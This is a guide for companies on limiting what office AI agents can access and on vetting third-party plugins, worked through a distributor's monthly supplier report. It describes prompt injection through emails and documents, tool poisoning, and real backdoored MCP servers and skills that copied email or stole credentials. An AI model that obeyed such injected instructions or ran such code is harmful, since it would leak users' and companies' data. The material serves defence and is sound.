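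This is a case of the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority to carry out a request for someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who used the company's compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, could name a file to receive debugging output.

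The compiler also kept the system's billing file up to date, so it had permission to write to that file, although ordinary users didn't. UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, explain that a user could name the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler would overwrite it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to the file. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and it used the system's authority for the user's request.

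The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities. A capability identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so a user who directs a program to a file must supply her own right to use it. Delegated access has a similar advantage, because the employee's request reaches the file store with her own authority.

An agent identity doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the distributor's agent acts on its own authority and has access to payroll, the junior analyst could still get the file by asking the agent for it. The identity makes it clearer in the records which agent opened the file, but her own rights are checked only in the on-behalf-of mode.

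A company that needs a shared connection can still follow the overlap rule by limiting the connected account to files that every user of the agent may already open. Nobody then gains access by asking the agent. The distributor could create a service account that can open only the Suppliers folder. This works only while everyone in the Slack channel is allowed to see supplier prices, so the company has to check new members too. Before the agent goes live, a junior employee should test the limit by asking it for a file she can't open herself.

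The overlap rule also doesn't account for who else can read a reply. If a manager who may see payroll asks about it in a channel, the rule permits the answer, but OpenAI notes that participants in a shared conversation can see @ChatGPT's replies. Questions about restricted files therefore belong in a private conversation.

The other case is a scheduled run with no employee present. Ibrahim and Li think agents should act only under a user's delegation, while Microsoft supports agents that act on their own authority. The analyst who scheduled the monthly supplier report is an obvious person to supply the rights for it. A job that checks system events overnight has no such person, so an agent identity with narrowly limited rights seems the better choice.

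Delegated access also doesn't stop a malicious email from misdirecting the agent, because the agent reads the email while it has all the analyst's access rights.

### When one agent passes work to another

The distributor might later divide the report among several agents. A coordinating agent could ask one helper to read the price lists and another to send the slides. If both helpers receive all of the coordinator's permissions, the helper that reads outsiders' emails can also send messages.

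*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, argues that an agent should pass on only the permissions that a subtask needs. The reading agent would get read access to suppliers' messages, and the sending agent would get the finished slides and permission to write to the 12 managers. The proposal also restricts which permissions an agent may pass on. If a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, the access tokens should stop working along the whole chain, so that a helper can't carry on after the coordinator has lost its access.

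Ibrahim and Li, researchers at Huawei, worked out how software could enforce limits like these. Their system keeps a live graph of who has delegated what to whom. Before an agent opens a file, the system checks for an unbroken chain of delegations from that agent back to a person who may open it. If the analyst's delegation expires, the chain breaks and every agent that depended on it loses access. They argue that OAuth handles such chains awkwardly because each additional agent would need another token nested inside the last.

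Delegation can be divided into six types. An employee could give an agent all her rights, or only the rights to certain actions and files. She could also attach a condition, such as working inside the company network, or a time limit. Another type limits how many times agents may pass the work on, and the last requires approval from several people.

In the paper's main example, a developer called Alice delegates to a planning agent, which lets one helper agent read documents and another change code. A document contains a malicious instruction to put the project's code into the live system. The reading helper may treat the instruction as legitimate, but it can't carry it out because it has no access to the code. Narrow permissions don't stop one agent from misleading another, though. The reading helper could repeat the instruction in its summary, and the planner might then ask the coding helper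 to act on it.

Ibrahim and Li proved that, under certain conditions, their system grants an agent access only if the chain of delegation starts with a person who has the same right and the agent has a session in the right part of the organisation. The proof doesn't ensure that each agent passes on less authority than it received, because whoever writes the policy sets the rules for reducing it. Their performance test used synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In the largest case, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median access check took under 7 milliseconds, although the average check took 2.2 times as long as without the agent rules. The system looks fast enough for office use, but the test involved no working agents or real attacks.

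Companies can already use a simpler version of this. Inside one organisation's Entra directory, a token can identify both the employee and the agent acting for her, according to TrueFoundry (2026), a vendor whose software connects to Entra. TrueFoundry adds that services outside Microsoft still need another way to identify the employee, such as a separate OAuth sign-in for each user. If the distributor's agent passes a question to another vendor's agent without identifying the junior analyst, the second agent may answer through its own shared connection, and she could again receive a file she isn't allowed to open.

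Until products narrow permissions automatically, the distributor can do so manually by building two agents with separate connections, one to read and one to send. It can give the reading agent no permission to send and have the analyst pass the finished slides to the sending agent.

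## Limiting what the agent can read and do

Splitting the supplier report between two agents keeps the reading agent from sending mail, but that agent can still open every file the analyst can, which is probably more than her job requires. The overlap rule doesn't correct this, because it takes her existing rights as its starting point. The company can narrow the agent's reach in four steps:

1. Clean up files that too many employees can already open.
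2. Set a ceiling for each role, so that an agent working for a purchasing analyst can never do more than purchasing requires.
3. Switch reading and writing on separately in each connector.
4. Remove whatever the particular task doesn't need.

Cleaning up file permissions comes first because the file store then enforces them for every agent product and for people. The other steps are mostly settings in one vendor's product, so the company would have to repeat them if it changed vendor.

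### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft defines oversharing as giving employees access to files they don't need for their jobs, and says it is generally accidental. Suppose somebody in HR shared a payroll file through a link that anyone in the company could open. The link did no harm for three years because nobody knew the file was there. An agent that searches everything an analyst can open could find it the first time she asks about warehouse costs. Delegated access wouldn't prevent this, because she has permission to open the file.

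SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for teams, has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users". In August 2026 Microsoft began releasing a report that lists the individual files shared through this group or the similar "Everyone" group. The distributor could start with payroll, contracts and personnel files, ask each owner who needs them, and replace company-wide access with named groups. A junior employee can then test the new permissions by searching for "salary" from her own account before anyone connects an agent. The distributor could fix access to the folders its pilot uses first and the rest later, since Microsoft's guidance for its Copilot assistant spreads this work over an optional pilot, deployment and normal operation.

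Many companies seem to have skipped this step. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 93% of more than 850 IT and security leaders were confident that their Microsoft 365 governance could support AI responsibly, but only 51% had completed an organisation-wide review after switching on the AI tools. ShareGate sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from alarming figures. In the year to spring 2026, activity that restricts access to files grew more than tenfold across 159 organisations using Google's office software, according to Material Security, another vendor. The increase could reflect fear of leaks as much as actual leaks.

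### A ceiling for each role

A role ceiling is the most an agent may do for anyone in a given job. For purchasing staff at the distributor, it might allow access to mail, supplier files and spreadsheets, but not to payroll or the system that pays invoices.

A permission ceiling written from a job description will probably miss some real work. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes this problem in a test set built around an invented software company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 plausible employee requests without seeing the list of permissions. In the first full set, Noyan found 46 instances where a request needed a permission outside the department's ceiling, and most of these requests looked like reasonable work. For example, engineers needed to read email from outside the company, which their ceiling didn't allow.

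Noyan widened the ceilings in some cases. In others, the company's policy needed to be clearer because the work belonged to another department. For instance, the legal department should send requests for personal data to the data team instead of querying the database itself. After these changes, a new set of requests produced only three violations. The distributor could do the same exercise with a few weeks of real requests from each department to find gaps before launch.

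Limiting an agent to its user's permissions is a coarse control, however, because an agent that summarises a document for an engineer has the same rights as one that repairs a live system for her.

### Reading and writing in each connector

An agent that can read a mailbox may leak its contents, and one with write access may damage records or send messages in someone's name. As of November 2026, owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can restrict a connector for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*. For example, they can let Claude search and summarise email but not send it. Individual users can't override the restriction.

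In ChatGPT, administrators can enable read and write actions separately for apps that support this. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, as of December 2026, also describes a setting for actions that an app gains later. The administrator can enable all new actions, enable only new read actions, or disable new actions. The distributor should choose one of the last two. Otherwise, an app that could only read and edit files when the company reviewed it might gain the ability to delete them. Disabling new actions doesn't turn off actions that are already enabled.

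Read-only access can still be dangerous. Noyan put reading the company database in the highest of three risk tiers because of what it holds. So the company also has to limit which records an agent can read. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes business software with 85 tools that checks separately what an agent may do and which records it may see. A store manager's agent may search support tickets, but it finds only those from the manager's own stores. The software also raises an action's risk level if it affects more than ten items or can't be undone, which would flag an agent about to delete a whole folder.

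Office products offer cruder versions of this. Where the control is available, OpenAI lets Enterprise administrators allow or block whole shared drives in Google Drive, but not individual folders or files. If the distributor keeps Suppliers and Payroll as folders on one shared drive, it would have to move the supplier files to a separate drive. Administrators also need to be careful with empty lists, because their effect varies between apps. An empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but clearing the lists of teams in the Microsoft Teams app removes their restrictions.

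### Which setting wins

ChatGPT has separate settings for who may use an app (role access), what the app may do (actions) and when it must ask for approval (permissions). If an administrator has switched off the "send email" action, an employee can't turn it back on by approving a message.

The setting that controls when ChatGPT asks before acting applies to conversations but not to workspace agents. Whoever builds a workspace agent chooses which actions it can take and when it asks first, subject to the workspace's policies. If the distributor uses a workspace agent for the monthly report, an administrator should check the builder's choices as well.

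Conflicts between roles are harder to predict because an employee often has several, such as one as a member of staff and another as a purchasing analyst. The table combines information from OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's guide to custom roles, both as of early December 2026.

| Situation | ChatGPT Enterprise | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
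| One of her roles grants a feature and another withholds it | She has it | She has it |
| The organisation-wide setting is off, but one of her roles turns the feature on | She has it if roles can set that permission, because the workspace setting is only a default | She doesn't have it, because the organisation's setting is a ceiling |
| The organisation-wide setting is on, but all her roles withhold the feature | She doesn't have it | She doesn't have it |

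In both products, a user with several roles gets the most permissive setting among them, so an administrator can't use one role to take away what another grants. Some security restrictions are exceptions. For example, ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode can block network features that an ordinary role allows.

Claude applies the same logic to each tool in a connector, which can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". It takes the most generous setting among the employee's roles, compares it with the organisation's policy for that tool and applies the stricter of the two. Suppose the distributor sets "send email" to "Needs approval" across the organisation and to "Blocked" in the purchasing role. The analyst has the purchasing role and an older all-staff role that sets the tool to "Always allow". The all-staff setting overrides the block because it is more generous, and the organisation's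 stricter policy then reduces her access to "Needs approval".

This mistake is easy to make because every existing role started with all connectors at "Always allow" once Anthropic enabled connector permissions, according to its *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans* as of November 2026. New roles started at "Needs approval". Anthropic recommends a small basic role for everyone and further roles that only add features, so the distributor should block sending in the all-staff role too and grant it only in a role for people who need it. If nobody's agent should send email, blocking it in the organisation's policy is simpler and safer.

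These controls also have gaps. Custom roles affect only members whose role is set to "Custom", so owners and ordinary users keep the access their built-in roles give them. Connector permissions don't cover the connectors an employee runs on her own computer, and they don't cover the browser. If the analyst has signed in to her mail in Chrome and the company allows Claude to use that browser, Claude may be able to send a message by clicking the Send button. A company that blocks the tool should also block the mail site in the browser.

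Administrators can use Claude's "View effective role" page to check what a member can do and which role grants it. Anthropic suggests moving one team to custom roles first and keeping a copy of the member list, because members who move without belonging to a suitable group lose access to all the features that roles control. OpenAI advises using new requests to test one item that should be available and one that shouldn't.

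### Narrowing to the task

Even a well-designed purchasing role has permissions that the monthly report doesn't use. To gauge how much these extra permissions matter, the distributor could weight each permission by the harm its misuse might do. The weights below are invented.

| Permission | Weight | Does the report need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 2 | Yes |
| Read files | 2 | Yes |
| Write to the spreadsheet | 1 | Yes |
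| Send mail inside the company | 2 | Yes |
| Send mail outside the company | 5 | No |
| Delete files | 5 | No |
| Change who can open a file | 5 | No |

With all seven permissions, the agent's exposure is 22. Limiting it to the four it needs cuts exposure by 68%, to 7. If the agent drafts the email and the analyst sends it, exposure falls to 5, 77% below the original level.

The percentage depends on the weights. If the three most dangerous permissions had a weight of 3 instead of 5, the same change would reduce exposure by 56%. The measure is therefore better for comparing two set-ups under the same weights than for stating how safe an agent is. Exposure also falls when a company removes permissions that the agent needs. If the distributor forgot to allow writing to the spreadsheet, exposure would fall by 73% instead of 68%, but the agent couldn't produce the report.

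Some permissions in such a table may not exist as separate switches. For example, a mail connector may have a single "send" tool for all recipients. The distributor would then need another check, such as the hook that compares recipients with the list of 12 managers.

Somebody can draw up this table once for a job that repeats every month. But employees type hundreds of different requests each day, and it isn't practical to draw up a table by hand for each one, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

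### Two studies of automatic scoping

Noyan's design gives an agent a permission only if it passes three checks. The role ceiling must allow the permission. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, must predict from the employee's request that the task needs it. Finally, the permission must not complete a forbidden combination, such as reading the database and sending email outside the company. The checks happen before the agent starts, so the agent can't influence which permissions it gets.

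*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) uses a test set that covers 15 permissions, such as reading email or writing to Slack. The main classifier for granting permissions was RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 requests and tested on another 100. In the recommended version, the classifier had to be 80% confident to grant a permission in the top risk tier, 60% in the middle tier and 40% in the lowest.

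Noyan measured exposure much as in the distributor's table, giving each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1. Four permissions had a weight of 3, eight had a weight of 2 and three had a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 permissions scored 31.

| What limits the agent | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
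| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, plus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for almost all of the reduction in exposure. Adding the role ceiling contributed another 0.2 points, but this wasn't a real gain, because it came from two tasks in which the ceiling removed a permission the task needed. The headline figure is also measured against an easy baseline, an agent with all 15 permissions. Compared with an agent that already has a role ceiling, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure, which is a better estimate of what a company with sensible roles would gain.

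The 84.4% reduction is close to the most that any correct system could achieve on this test, because the tasks do need some permissions. With the classifier alone, the average task kept permissions worth 4.89 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary, so a perfect classifier would have removed slightly less than 86%. The tested classifier's main problem is that it withheld permissions the tasks needed.

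Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a deployable system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision here is the share of granted permissions that were correct, averaged over the 15 permissions. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model given six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary ones. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the true rate for the role ceiling and classifier together, measured at 23%, could be anywhere from about 16% to 32%.

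The rules against forbidden combinations of permissions made no difference while the classifier was working, because it never granted such a combination. Noyan also tested what would happen if an attacker got past the classifier and the agent fell back to its role ceiling. In that case, the rules reduced the ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% and left the other three unchanged. They also blocked 6% of legitimate engineering tasks, 22% of security tasks and 31% of data tasks. A department's ceiling often contains both permissions in a forbidden pair, and the rules removed one even when the task didn't need both. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use both. In principle, that would have spared 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested it with a working agent.

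Nobody knows how well these results would carry over to a real office. Noyan designed the permissions, the labelling rules and the classifier, and a language model both wrote the requests and labelled what each one needed. One reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests and also settled the disagreements with the model's labels. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.917 before the disagreements were settled and 0.967 afterwards, but this shows only that the reviewer and the model applied the rules similarly. Noyan had also adjusted the ceilings to suit the generated requests, so the 2% in the table is probably too low for a company that hasn't done the same. The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, and real employees may write requests that give it little information, such as "can you sort out the thing from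 yesterday".

All the test requests were harmless, so the studies measure how many permissions an attacker would find, not how often an attack would succeed. Someone who can alter the request may also get the classifier to grant more permissions. The design assumes that a task's needs are clear at the start, but an agent investigating a fault may not know it needs to see the source code until it has read the first report.

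The distributor can avoid most of these problems for its monthly report, because the request hardly changes and a person can list the permissions it needs. A classifier would be more useful for employees' one-off requests, but the evidence doesn't yet support letting it block their work.

### The case for broad permissions

Some companies will prefer to give agents broad access and watch what they do. Nobody can predict every file an agent will need, and an agent that stops to ask for access may save its user no time. Strict limits can also lead to workarounds. If the agent can't open a price list, an analyst may download it and paste it into a personal chatbot account, where the company has no control over it.

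If 23 of every 100 tasks stop because the agent lacks a permission, and each takes ten minutes to sort out, the company loses almost four hours per 100 tasks. Withholding a permission that can do little damage, such as reading the holiday calendar, is not worth that lost time. But one email that sends every supplier's prices to a competitor could do far more harm, and the agent never needs permission to send email for the report. Employees also notice when a task stops and can ask for the missing permission, whereas nobody notices an unnecessary permission until somebody misuses it.

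It is also easier to start with narrow access and widen it later. According to Anthropic's training material for administrators, widening access doesn't disrupt members' work, while removing a connector or write permission breaks the workflows they have built on it. Employees who start with broad access may object if the company later tries to restrict it.

Noyan proposes an observe-only mode for companies that are unsure about stricter limits. The agent can still do everything its role allows, while the system records each tool call that the stricter limits would have blocked. This gives no protection during the trial, so the distributor should still block external email, deletion and sharing changes from the start. After a month or two, the record would show which of the other limits would have interrupted real work. If the analyst's agent regularly opens a freight folder that the stricter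 limits leave out, the distributor should allow access to the folder before enforcing them, or the analyst will find another way to get the files.

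## Checking a third-party plugin before admitting it

A company can give its agent only the permissions a job needs and still lose data through a plugin, because the plugin's own code may run outside those limits. Permission systems are often built on the assumption that this code isn't malicious. Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, and only six treated third-party tools as possible attackers. Someone therefore has to inspect a plugin before employees install it.

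### What each part could do

Suppose the distributor finds a free plugin called supplier-report, advertised as able to do the distributor's monthly job. The plugin is invented, but its parts are typical.

| Part | If it is faulty | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the skill | The agent rounds every price to a whole number | The agent includes competitors' prices when it writes to one supplier |
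| Script inside the skill | It overwrites last month's column | It searches the computer for passwords |
| Connector | It returns last month's prices | The operator keeps a copy of every price list the agent sends |
| MCP server on the employee's computer | It attaches the wrong file to an email | It copies emails, or reads files the agent never asked for |
| Hook | It blocks a correct email | It sends the details of every tool call to a stranger |

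The damage a plugin can do depends on where its code runs. In Claude Code, a plugin's hooks, sub-agents and MCP servers run on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* as of November 2026. If an owner sets a plugin to install automatically for everyone, it also installs in Claude Code for employees who sign in there with their Claude account. A reviewer who considers only Cowork's isolated cloud sessions could therefore approve a hook that later runs on a programmer's laptop.

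Even an honest publisher's plugin can expose a company to attack if it contains security flaws. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 such flaws from 45 MCP servers.

### The email connector that copied every message

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server was a copy of one made by Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software. Postmark had put its code in a public repository but not on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages, and someone else published the copy there as postmark-mcp. Koi found that 15 versions worked normally before version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email sent through the server to an outside address.

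Postmark confirmed the impersonation and the backdoor, and said it was not involved with the package. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also dates the malicious behaviour from version 1.0.16 and credits Google's open-source security team.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September, and the OSV entry appeared on 26 September, so all 15 clean versions came out within 11 days. Koi warned that such a tool can be legitimate for months, though this one had a shorter record. It is uncertain how widely the package was used. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations used it, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads in total.

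Most of the distributor's other precautions would have missed this theft. The hook checks recipients against the list of 12 managers before the tool call, but the MCP server adds the extra address afterwards. An approval prompt would show the same 12 names. Because the copy travelled as ordinary email, a list of permitted network destinations probably wouldn't have stopped it either. Koi advised users to search their email logs for the outside address.

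The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this didn't remove it from computers where people had already installed it.

### Hostile skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its public registry of skills. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign. A Koi researcher used his own OpenClaw agent to help with the audit, and the company says he validated every finding. By 16 February 2026, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824.

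Most of these skills delivered their attack through their documentation, which listed a "prerequisite" that the user had to install first. On Windows this was a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't look inside. On a Mac the user had to paste a command into the Terminal, and the command downloaded a program that steals passwords, browser data and documents. Seventeen of the fakes claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Calendar, Sheets and Drive, so office users were among the targets.

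A few skills worked differently. Two contained a working search tool for a betting market, with a backdoor around line 180 of the code. When somebody used the search, the backdoor gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Another skill was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

Koi sells protection against hostile software, so its count needs support from other sources. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites two other security companies. Bitdefender reported malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks, and Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the registry were spreading the same Mac malware. The companies' percentages differ, but it seems clear that the registry contained hundreds of hostile skills.

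### What scanners find in public skills

ClawHub's early weeks may have been unusually bad. Two research groups looked at far more skills. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared the results of several scanners, then checked whether flagged skills made sense in the software projects they came from. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran suspicious skills in isolation and watched what they did. A third study, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), tested scanners on skills already known to be malicious or harmless.

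| Study | Sample | Share flagged | Result of closer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and the code-hosting site GitHub | 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner and marketplace | 15 of 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries | 4,287 (4.4%) | 157 confirmed malicious, or 3.7% of those flagged |
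| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills | Cisco's scanner flagged 73 of the malicious skills and 33 of the harmless ones | False-positive rate of 55% |

Different scanners also produce different results. Of 27,111 skills examined by five scanners, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33. Some false alarms occur because harmless and hostile skills often do similar things. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), an account by the publisher of a skill library, describes scanner rules that raise an alarm when a skill reads its own access key and contacts its own service, as many connectors must. The publisher has an interest in dismissing alarms, but it also reports fixing one genuine problem that a scanner found.

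Suppose 10 of every 1,000 skills in a catalogue are malicious. At the rates reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Cisco's scanner would flag about nine of them, along with about 545 harmless ones. A flag would raise the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to only 1.6%, while a clean result would lower it to 0.2%. False alarms are probably less common in ordinary use, because the same scanner flagged only 14–17% of the marketplace skills that Holzbauer and colleagues tested. But even if it wrongly flagged 15% of harmless skills, about 94% of its flags would be false. A company should therefore read the flagged line before rejecting a plugin.

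The check behind the reassuring 0.52% figure had large gaps. It left out ClawHub, because skills there have no GitHub project to compare them with. To save money, the researchers gave the AI model that did the comparison at most 100 lines from each of up to three project files. If these were the first 100 lines, the model would have missed a backdoor at line 180 or the one in postmark-mcp at line 231. Two people inspected a random sample of the flagged projects and judged all 18 still online to be harmless.

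Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the skills they caught. They ran each of the 4,287 candidates in an isolated container with fake passwords and monitored its files and network traffic. These tests flagged 762 skills, which two researchers then reviewed by hand. The registries later removed all 157 skills confirmed as malicious. But each run lasted at most 60 seconds, and the researchers didn't run the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns, so 157 is a minimum.

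That minimum is 0.16% of the sample, compared with 12% in Koi's first audit of ClawHub. Some of the difference comes from the methods, but the choice of catalogue probably matters a great deal too.

MCP servers are harder to survey because many run on their operators' machines. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry in August and scanned source code for 14,353 of them. Servers that had silently changed what they advertised between versions had almost three times the odds of a high-severity finding. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live servers in July and reported tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description) on 47 of them, or 11%. These are also scanner findings, so they don't prove that 11% of operators are hostile.

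### Why a tool's description is weak evidence

Reading a plugin's tool descriptions is much quicker than reading its code, and a model can do it for hundreds of tools. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well this works. Yan gave Claude Sonnet 5 the name, description and expected inputs of 100 tools that hadn't been used to refine the model's instructions, and asked it to label what each tool could do, such as send, delete or spend money. Three people had labelled the same tools from the same information.

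The model's full set of labels matched the human labels for 69.0% of the tools, and the main action matched for 90.0%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical set might give better results. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, its action labels for five of them varied between runs.

These mistakes matter when a permission rule depends on the labels. In Yan's simulation, rules banning a given kind of action let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

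Even perfect agreement would show only that the model and the people understood a description in the same way, because nobody in this test ran the tools or read their code. A model would presumably have labelled the email tool in postmark-mcp as sending messages, and that label would have been correct both before and after the server began stealing those messages. Yan tested no deliberately misleading descriptions, and concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. The same caution applies to connector tools labelled read-only, since the connector's author supplies the label.

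### What marketplaces check

A marketplace listing may mean that somebody examined the plugin, or only that somebody found it on GitHub. The table combines Anthropic's guide, as of November 2026, with what Holzbauer and colleagues found at three public marketplaces in March.

| Catalogue | What the operator does | What it leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's built-in marketplaces | Anthropic provides plugins for functions such as legal and finance | Deciding which plugins to offer, and reviewing hooks before making a plugin compulsory |
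| A company's own marketplace in Claude | Claude accepts a valid ZIP file under 200 MB, or validates plugins as it copies them from a repository | Judging whether the plugin is safe |
| ClawHub | It reviews and hosts skills, and scans them with VirusTotal and an AI model | Interpreting the alarms, which covered 46.8% of skills |
| SkillsDirectory | It moderates submissions and applies more than 50 scanning rules | Checking who now controls the GitHub repository |
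| Skills.sh | It lists skills from GitHub and shows results from several scanners, but doesn't authenticate publishers | Checking the publisher and the repository |

Claude can also restrict which marketplaces employees may add, but this restriction doesn't cover plugin files they upload themselves. A plugin can also come from an approved source without anyone having read its code.

Where a skill is hosted matters, as well as whether it has been scanned. Skills.sh fetches each skill from GitHub when a user installs it. If the original publisher has renamed their account, an attacker may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills, in seven repositories, that somebody could have taken over, including one with 2,032 downloads. The researchers kept the account names reserved so that nobody else could use them.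 ClawHub is less exposed to this because it distributes the files itself, though that didn't keep hostile publishers out.

### A review in seven steps

The distributor should first ask whether it needs the plugin. If supplier-report is mostly a page of instructions, the analyst can probably write her own faster than a colleague can check someone else's. If the distributor still wants the plugin, it can review it in this order, starting with the checks that take the least effort.

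1. Confirm the publisher and source. The reviewer starts at the official website of the service and follows its link to the plugin, instead of searching a marketplace by name. This would have exposed postmark-mcp without anyone reading its code, and it catches the 29 skills whose names imitated ClawHub's own. It doesn't catch an honest publisher who turns hostile or loses control of an account. A good reputation isn't proof either, since according to Koi the publisher of postmark-mcp used his real name and had many legitimate projects.

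2. Compare the requested permissions with the job. A plugin that formats slides has no reason to read a mailbox, and the company can refuse it on that ground alone. This step can't detect misuse of a permission the plugin needs. An email connector has to be able to send email.

3. Read the instructions, hooks and scripts. Someone who understands code should open every file, including the parts that run only during normal use, as the backdoor in the betting skills did. The reviewer should read the instructions as plain text, because comments and invisible characters may not appear on a formatted page. Any request to install something else needs its own review, and the company should refuse files that nobody can open or decipher. A scanner is useful here as a second reader. The work may be smaller than it sounds, since only 12–16% of the skills that Holzbauer and colleagues collected from Skills.sh,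 SkillsDirectory and GitHub contained a script, although 44% of those on ClawHub did. Reading can still miss code that the plugin downloads later or that runs on the publisher's server. For a plugin that an employee made in Claude, the reviewer has to ask for the files, because Anthropic's inventory page shows administrators only its details and sharing status.

4. List where the data goes. The reviewer writes down every outside address in the code and documentation, who operates it and what it receives. This should reveal an undisclosed recipient such as the one in the weather skill. It won't show what a legitimate recipient does with the data afterwards, so the distributor needs a contract with any service that receives its price lists.

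5. Run a trial with fake data. The company sets up a spare computer with an invented mailbox, false prices and a few fake passwords, and runs the whole monthly job several times. Afterwards the reviewer checks the network log and the mail service's list of recipients, not the agent's summary. This would have caught the blind copy in version 1.0.16. It can also catch honest faults, for instance if one fake price list is in euros and another in dollars. A plugin that waits a month, or acts only when it sees a real customer's name, would pass.

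6. Pin the version. The company records exactly which version it reviewed, keeps a copy of the files and installs from that copy. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp would not have received the malicious line. A pinned plugin also doesn't receive security fixes, so somebody has to review each update before releasing it. Pinning works badly for an MCP server on the publisher's machines, because the publisher can change the code there at any time. The public MCP registry doesn't keep versions of tool definitions, as *Same Name, Different Server* found, so the reviewer should save the list of tools and descriptions and compare it with the live one at intervals. Even this won't reveal a change in the server's code that leaves the descriptions alone.

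7. Name an owner. This is an employee who knows why the company uses the plugin, reads the publisher's security notices and keeps a list of who has it installed. The check detects nothing by itself, but when somebody exposes the next postmark-mcp, the owner can find the affected computers and replace any passwords that went through its emails. For supplier-report the analyst is the natural choice, with a colleague from IT as her deputy.

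## Distributing, updating and withdrawing plugins

After reviewing supplier-report, the distributor has to give everyone in purchasing the same files and be able to withdraw them later. If the analyst emails the ZIP file to four colleagues, nobody will update their copies, and the plugin's owner won't know if one of them passes it on to the sales team. A private marketplace gives employees one place to install plugins and lets administrators decide who gets each one. Anthropic introduced private marketplaces for Cowork on 24 February 2026 and documents them in more detail than most vendors do.

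### Uploading files or syncing a repository

As of November 2026, owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can create a plugin marketplace if they have enabled both Cowork and Skills. They can add plugins to it in two ways.

The simpler way is to upload each plugin as a ZIP file. The plugin then stays the same until somebody uploads a new file with the same plugin name, which overwrites the old version for everyone. An optional scan can reject files it flags as malicious. The administrator should keep the previous ZIP file in case the new version is faulty.

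The other way is to connect a repository on GitHub or GitLab, from which Claude copies the plugins. These sites record who changed each line. They also help security by letting a second person see exactly which lines have changed before accepting an update. But anyone who can change the main branch (the copy of the files that Claude reads) can change what employees' agents run, so a company that uses this method should require a second person to approve every change to that branch.

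Anthropic recommends keeping plugins in a repository if several developers work on them, and uploading them for teams outside engineering. The distributor has only a few plugins, and its analyst doesn't use GitHub, so it should probably upload its plugins.

A company's repository can also list plugins whose files are stored elsewhere, including in a stranger's public repository. Claude syncs only if the company's own repository has changed, and then it replaces all the plugins. A small edit to one plugin, such as a typo fix, could therefore bring in a stranger's unreviewed change to another. To prevent this, the company can copy the reviewed files into its own repository or list the exact commit (a saved state of the files with a unique identifier) that it reviewed.

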